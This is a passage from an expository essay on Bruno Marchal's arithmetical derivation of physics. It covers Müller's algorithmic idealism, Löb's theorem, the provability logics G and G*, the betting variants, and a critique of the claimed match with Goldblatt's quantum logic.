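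Schmidhuber's approach doesn't need to treat conscious observers specially. In his exchange with Marchal, he said that if consciousness is well defined and some computable observers have it, the program will compute those observers. He also said that he doesn't need to define consciousness any more than he needs to define love.

### Müller's derivation

The physicist Markus Müller, in *Law without law* (2020), takes the mathematics further than either of them. Like Marchal, whose 1988 and 1991 papers he cites, he starts with the observer and treats the external world as something to explain. He postulates only that universal induction, an idealised method for extrapolating patterns from data, determines the probability of what any observer sees next.

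Müller (2026) explains the simplest version in *Algorithmic Idealism*. An observer's state is a string of 0s and 1s, x, and the next state adds one digit, b. The chance of b is the probability that a universal computer fed random digits will print b next, given that it has already printed x. Simple continuations are more likely because more of the random inputs produce them. After a long run of n ones, the chance that the next digit is a 0 is typically of the order of 1/n.

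Ray Solomonoff devised this method for predicting an unknown world. If some computable process generates the digits, the method's predictions almost certainly approach the true probabilities in the long run. Müller instead makes the method the fundamental law and proves that, in the long run, observers will see what they would have seen in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws.

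Müller's approach answers the white rabbit problem, because regularities in an observer's past tend to persist. It also allows unequal probabilities, because a process that gives 1 with probability 2/3 has a short program, even though the digits it produces look complicated. But Müller postulates the weights, whereas Marchal hopes to derive them from comp.

The result also does not single out quantum theory. Müller's observers might seem to live in a quantum world, but he predicts only that the laws they find will be simple and probabilistic. He does have a theorem in which observers can violate Bell's inequalities but cannot send signals faster than light. He calls it preliminary because it rests on too many assumptions.

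Oddly, the model's observers also never forget anything. Digits can only be added to a state, so each state contains all the earlier ones. Müller says this assumption isn't well founded, and he is working on a version in which observers can lose information and the theorems still hold.

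## How does the paper relate to Marchal's derivations from arithmetic?

The argument about the dropped pen describes where physics should come from, but gives no way to calculate any of it. Marchal's second argument, AUDA, is meant to supply one. It is the arithmetical version, which restates the thought experiments in the logic of what a machine can prove about itself. In his November 2001 message to Dai about the article, Marchal summed up his thesis as "UDA + AUDA".

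Marchal's 1998 Lille thesis already contained the logics he needs for the arithmetical version, under the names he still uses, so that version was not a later addition, even though the 2004 paper presents it after the thought experiments. The long Brussels text that preceded the thesis has proofs that a computer can decide which formulas belong to these logics.

The exchange with Dai gives mixed evidence about how much of this the 2001 article contains. Dai wanted to read books on metamathematics before commenting further, which suggests that the article uses some logic. But he had to ask what "G*" meant after seeing it in one of Marchal's posts, so the article probably doesn't explain this central part of the arithmetical version at any length. The details below come from the 2004 paper and later messages.

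### Interviewing a machine

Marchal (2006), in *ROADMAP 1 (main acronyms)*, describes the trick as interviewing a universal machine instead of you. The traveller from Brussels needed some folk psychology to understand the question about survival, but a machine that proves theorems needs none. Marchal says that this completely eliminates the assumption about the doctor. The theorems do hold whether or not anyone could survive with a digital brain, but only the thought experiments give us a reason to think that the theorems have anything to do with physics.

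The machine Marchal interviews proves theorems of arithmetic, one after another, forever. It uses ordinary logic and mathematical induction, and everything it proves about itself is correct. Marchal admits that for complicated machines there is no constructive way to pick out a correct one, so he assumes that he has one.

Bp means "the machine proves p". Kurt Gödel showed how to turn Bp into a statement about numbers by giving each proof a code number and expressing the rules for checking proofs as arithmetic. The machine can therefore prove theorems about its own proofs. This is third-person self-reference, which Marchal compares to a patient discussing a description of their body with the surgeon.

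### Löb's theorem

Here f stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not". The machine is consistent if ¬Bf is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind can't prove ¬Bf. Even a proof wouldn't be very reassuring, because an inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains.

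In 1955 Martin Löb found a more general result. If the machine proves Bp → p ("if I prove p, then p is true"), it also proves p. In a 2005 message, Marchal gives the example of convincing such a machine that if it ever proves Santa Claus exists, then he does. The machine is then also convinced that Santa exists.

In the 2004 paper, Marchal explains the proof with a story in the style of the logician Raymond Smullyan. A teacher tells an anxious student that if he ever believes he will pass his exam, he will pass. The student trusts his teacher but doesn't believe he will pass. He visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and a priestess there tells him that if he ever believes she is a knight, he will pass.

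The student supposes that he comes to believe the priestess is a knight. He would then believe what she said, and he would also know that he believed she was a knight, so he would believe he would pass. By the teacher's rule, he would pass. So if he believes she is a knight, he will pass. This is what she told him, so she must be a knight. Now that he believes this, he also believes he will pass.

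A machine doesn't need the island. For any statement s, Gödel's methods provide a statement k for which the machine can prove

k ↔ (Bk → s)

and k then does the work of "the priestess is a knight". Gödel's theorem follows if we put f in place of p, since Bf → f is just another way to write ¬Bf. If the machine proved that, it would also prove f.

### What is provable and what is true

In 1976 Robert Solovay found the complete laws of this kind of self-reference for statements built from B and the ordinary connectives. They form two systems. The first, G, contains what the machine can prove about its own provability. Its axioms are Löb's formula, B(Bp → p) → Bp, and B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq), which means that the machine can combine its theorems. G is also closed under necessitation, so if p is a theorem, Bp is too.

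G* contains everything true about the machine's provability, including truths the machine can't prove. Its axioms are the theorems of G and every formula Bp → p, and it lacks the necessitation rule. With necessitation, the axiom Bf → f would give B(Bf → f), Bf would follow by Löb's formula, and the system would prove f. The machine's consistency, ¬Bf, is in G* but not in G.

A computer can decide whether a formula belongs to G or G*. Marchal's website has Lisp programs for this, *Démonstrateurs de théorèmes propositionnels pour G, G*, S4Grz, IL, Z, Z**. To test whether a formula belongs to G*, the program finds every part of the formula that has the form BX and checks whether G proves the formula from the assumptions BX → X.

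Marchal represents the states the dovetailer reaches with Σ₁ statements, which say that some number has a property a machine can check. For these statements only, he adds the axiom p → Bp. If "Program 12 eventually stops" is true, for example, the machine can prove it by running the program until it stops. The axiom can't apply to every statement, because one instance, ¬Bf → B¬Bf, would contradict Gödel's theorem. Albert Visser proved that G with this axiom is the complete logic for Σ₁ statements. Marchal calls this logic V, and the corresponding system of truths V*.

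### Knowing and betting

So far the machine's statements about itself have described it only from outside, but the thought experiments depend on the first-person view. Marchal bases his definition of that view on the suggestion in Plato's *Theaetetus* that knowledge is true opinion, then adds two variants.

| Variant | Definition | Marchal's later label | Logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing p | Bp and p | the knowable | S4Grz |
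| Betting on p | Bp and ¬B¬p | the observable | Z, Z* |
| Betting correctly on p | Bp and ¬B¬p and p | the experienceable | X, X* |

These three definitions apply to exactly the same statements as Bp, because everything a correct machine proves is true. But the machine can't prove that they do, so each definition obeys different laws. Marchal (2015) says that without incompleteness they would all collapse into ordinary logic.

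The paper's list of twelve systems confused Joseph Knight, a reader who assumed that each came from adding an axiom. Knight (2013), in *The 12 systems*, asked for the procedure, and Marchal explained that he doesn't choose the axioms. He takes a formula, replaces each "box" (the logician's symbol for necessity) with one of the definitions above, and checks whether the result is provable, or true, for the machine. If it is, the formula is a law of the system. Applying three definitions to G, G*, V and V* gives twelve systems, but only ten are different, because for knowledge the provable laws and the true laws are the same.

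The knowing variant is relevant to Marchal's claim that nobody can know their substitution level. Because the machine can't prove that its knowledge coincides with what it proves, it can't identify itself, as a knower, with any machine it can describe. Marchal suggests this might explain why people are reluctant to accept an artificial brain.

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013), which is independent of Marchal's work, describes it as well known that an idealised knowing machine can't know which program represents its knowledge. But the proofs all assume that the machine knows that whatever it knows is true. Alexander drops this assumption and constructs a machine that does know its own code. Marchal defines knowledge as "Bp and p", which includes p, so the assumption is trivially true for his knower and the older result applies. It might not apply under a different definition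 of knowledge.

Marchal's derivation of physics starts from betting. If the machine proves p, then p holds in every consistent continuation of its beliefs. But this would be trivially true if the machine had no consistent continuation. He therefore adds ¬B¬p, which requires at least one continuation in which p holds. In the pen example, the pen must fall in every continuation, and at least one continuation must exist. Marchal (2016) calls this the "measure one" on the computations, meaning a probability of 1.

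### Deriving the quantum formula

Let Np be the betting variant, (Bp and ¬B¬p), read as "p is certain". Then p is possible if its negation isn't certain. Let Qp be this condition, ¬N¬p, which expands to (Bp or ¬B¬p).

The 2004 paper states the next result without giving the steps, but they are short. Let p be a Σ₁ statement, such as "program 12 eventually stops".

1. Suppose p is true. By the dovetailer axiom, Bp.
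2. The machine can check its own proof, so BBp.
3. Qp follows from Bp, and the machine can prove that it does, so B(Qp).
4. Qp is also true. A correct machine doesn't prove false statements, so it doesn't prove the negation of Qp. That is ¬B¬(Qp).
5. Steps 3 and 4 together are the definition of N(Qp).

If p is true, it is certain that p is possible, or in symbols, p → N(¬N¬p). Marchal calls this formula the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation".

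### Goldblatt's theorem

Some quantum logic helps explain the name. In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann noticed that statements about quantum systems don't obey all the usual laws of logic. Suppose a physicist prepares an electron whose spin is certain to be "right" along a horizontal axis. A vertical measurement will give "up" or "down", so the spin is right, and it is up or down. The distributive law of ordinary logic then implies that the spin is either right and up, or right and down. Quantum logic rejects this law because no quantum state has definite spin values along both axes.

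In 1974 the logician Robert Goldblatt showed how to translate a minimal version of quantum logic into the Brouwersche system, a logic of necessity and possibility. Its axioms are Marchal's formula, the usual rule for combining necessities, and Np → p. A basic statement p becomes N(¬N¬p), and ¬A becomes N(¬A′), where A′ is the translation of A. Minimal quantum logic proves a statement exactly when the Brouwersche system proves its translation.

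One can picture the formula as describing quantum states, where two states are linked if a measurement on one could find the other. The formula expresses the symmetry of this link: if measuring the first state could find the second, measuring the second could also find the first. In Marchal's quite different derivation, the same formula holds because a machine can verify that a program has stopped.

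### How close is the match?

Goldblatt's system satisfies the formula for every statement and is closed under necessitation, whereas Marchal has the formula only for Σ₁ statements, and his betting logics are not closed under necessitation. When Knight noticed the problem in 2014, Marchal confirmed it with essentially this example. A statement such as 1 + 1 = 2 is certain exactly when the machine is consistent (¬Bf), which it is. But for this certainty to be certain in turn, the machine would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

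Marchal welcomed this departure from the ordinary semantics of possible worlds, because he thought the computations in the UDA should have a structure closer to the points on a line. In the 2004 paper, he says that having the formula for basic statements is all one needs to apply Goldblatt's translation and get "reasonable" quantum logics. But a calculation with 1 + 1 = 2 shows that something goes wrong:

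- The translation of 1 + 1 = 2 comes down to ¬Bf, which is true.
- The translation of its negation is N(Bf), which comes down to (BBf and ¬Bf).
- The translation of its double negation is therefore N(BBf → Bf).

For the last line to be true, the machine must prove BBf → Bf. By Löb's theorem, it would then also prove Bf, its own inconsistency. A correct machine never does that, so the double negation is false although the original statement is true. Even in minimal quantum logic, a statement always implies its double negation. Under Goldblatt's translation, the betting variant therefore doesn't give minimal quantum logic or anything stronger. Marchal's own term, "quasi-quantum", seems right, though he might still find a translation that works better.

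The formula also holds in classical logic if "certain" and "possible" both mean "true", so it isn't distinctively quantum either. Quantum logic is unusual because the distributive law fails in it, and the formula alone doesn't imply that.

Minimal quantum logic would in any case be a small part of quantum mechanics. It contains no probabilities between 0 and 1, so it can't describe the particle with a 1/3 chance of giving "up". It also has no time, so nothing in it corresponds to the real Schrödinger equation. The logic of the subspaces that physicists use obeys a further law, orthomodularity. The 2004 paper leaves open whether any of the arithmetical logics obeys this law, and it also leaves open the question about Bell's inequalities. Marchal conjectures that one could define a quantum computer in these logics, perhaps after adding "for all" and "there exists", but those additions make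 the provability logics undecidable.

Marchal had also expected one quantum logic but found three, because the formula holds for all the variants in the table. He writes that he doesn't know whether this is good or bad news for comp, and notes that physicists have a labyrinth of quantum logics too. Having three makes comp harder to test, because if one disagreed with experiment, a defender could switch to another, unless the thought experiments settle beforehand which one is physics. Marchal says that betting is the literal translation of the UDA's conclusion, so the betting variant is the one to test.

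One of the three was missing from the 1998 thesis because Marchal thought that adding p → Bp to the logic of knowledge would make knowing p the same as p being true, which would leave nothing to study. In a note to the 2004 paper, he admits this was a mistake. Knowledge and truth do coincide for a Σ₁ statement, but they can differ for its negation. For example, a program may run forever without the machine ever being able to prove, and so to know, that it does.

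### Sensations

Marchal also uses the gap between proof and truth to explain sensations. Z1* contains the true laws of betting on Σ₁ statements, and Z1 contains the ones the machine can prove. Marchal proposes that the laws in Z1* but not in Z1 describe sensations, or qualia, such as what it is like to see red. He makes the same proposal for X1* and X1. A person who sees red is sure of the experience but can't prove it to anyone else, and there are likewise truths that a correct machine can't prove. He considers this account of sensations the main advantage of comp over ordinary physics, whose method has to leave out the first person.

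The analogy gives a reason why a machine might be unable to communicate some truths about itself, but it doesn't explain why any of those truths should feel like something. The standard example of a true statement that a machine can't prove is its own consistency, which doesn't much resemble a pain or a colour. Consistency is also easy to put into words, whereas people find it hard to describe red to someone who has never seen it.

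Separating sensations from physical laws raises a further difficulty. The fourth step of the derivation above relied on the machine's correctness, which the machine can't prove. If it could prove p → N(Qp) for p = "1 + 1 = 2", it would have proved its own consistency. So the quantum formula belongs to Z1* but not to Z1. Marchal's criterion therefore classes it with sensations, although he set out to explain physical laws that people can share.

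### Work after 2004

Eric Vandenbussche made the clearest technical advance in an unpublished manuscript of 2005. Marchal had known that a computer could decide the betting logics, but he had no finite list of axioms for them. As Marchal explained it to Knight, Vandenbussche noticed that one can recover ordinary provability from betting:

Bp ↔ (Np or ¬N¬f)

The last part, ¬N¬f, is true only if the machine is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything, including p. If it is consistent, Bp and Np coincide. One can therefore rewrite the known axioms for provability as axioms for betting. This works for Z, Z*, Z1 and Z1*, but not for the X logics, because of their extra "and p". Marchal was still looking for axioms for the X logics and S4Grz1 in 2013, and in March 2014 he answered "Not much" when Knight asked what was known about the X logics.

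Marchal's later papers give the scheme a more philosophical setting. A 2007 conference paper presents it as a purely arithmetical but empirically falsifiable interpretation of the third-century philosopher Plotinus's theory of matter. By 2013 Marchal was calling the variants "hypostases", Plotinus's word for the levels of reality. He published *The East, the West and the Universal Machine* in a biophysics journal in 2017 and a paper on religion, science and theology in 2018.

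Marchal listed these for the physicist Lawrence Crowell in August 2020, but recommended the 2004 paper as his summary. In the same message, which Crowell (2020) quotes in reply, he rejects the idea that the universe is an algorithm, with the slogan "IF I am a machine, then what I am not is NOT a machine". By his account, no program can make the kind of prediction needed for the dropped pen. A computer can check the general laws of betting, as the Lisp programs do, but it can't work out everything a particular person should bet on.
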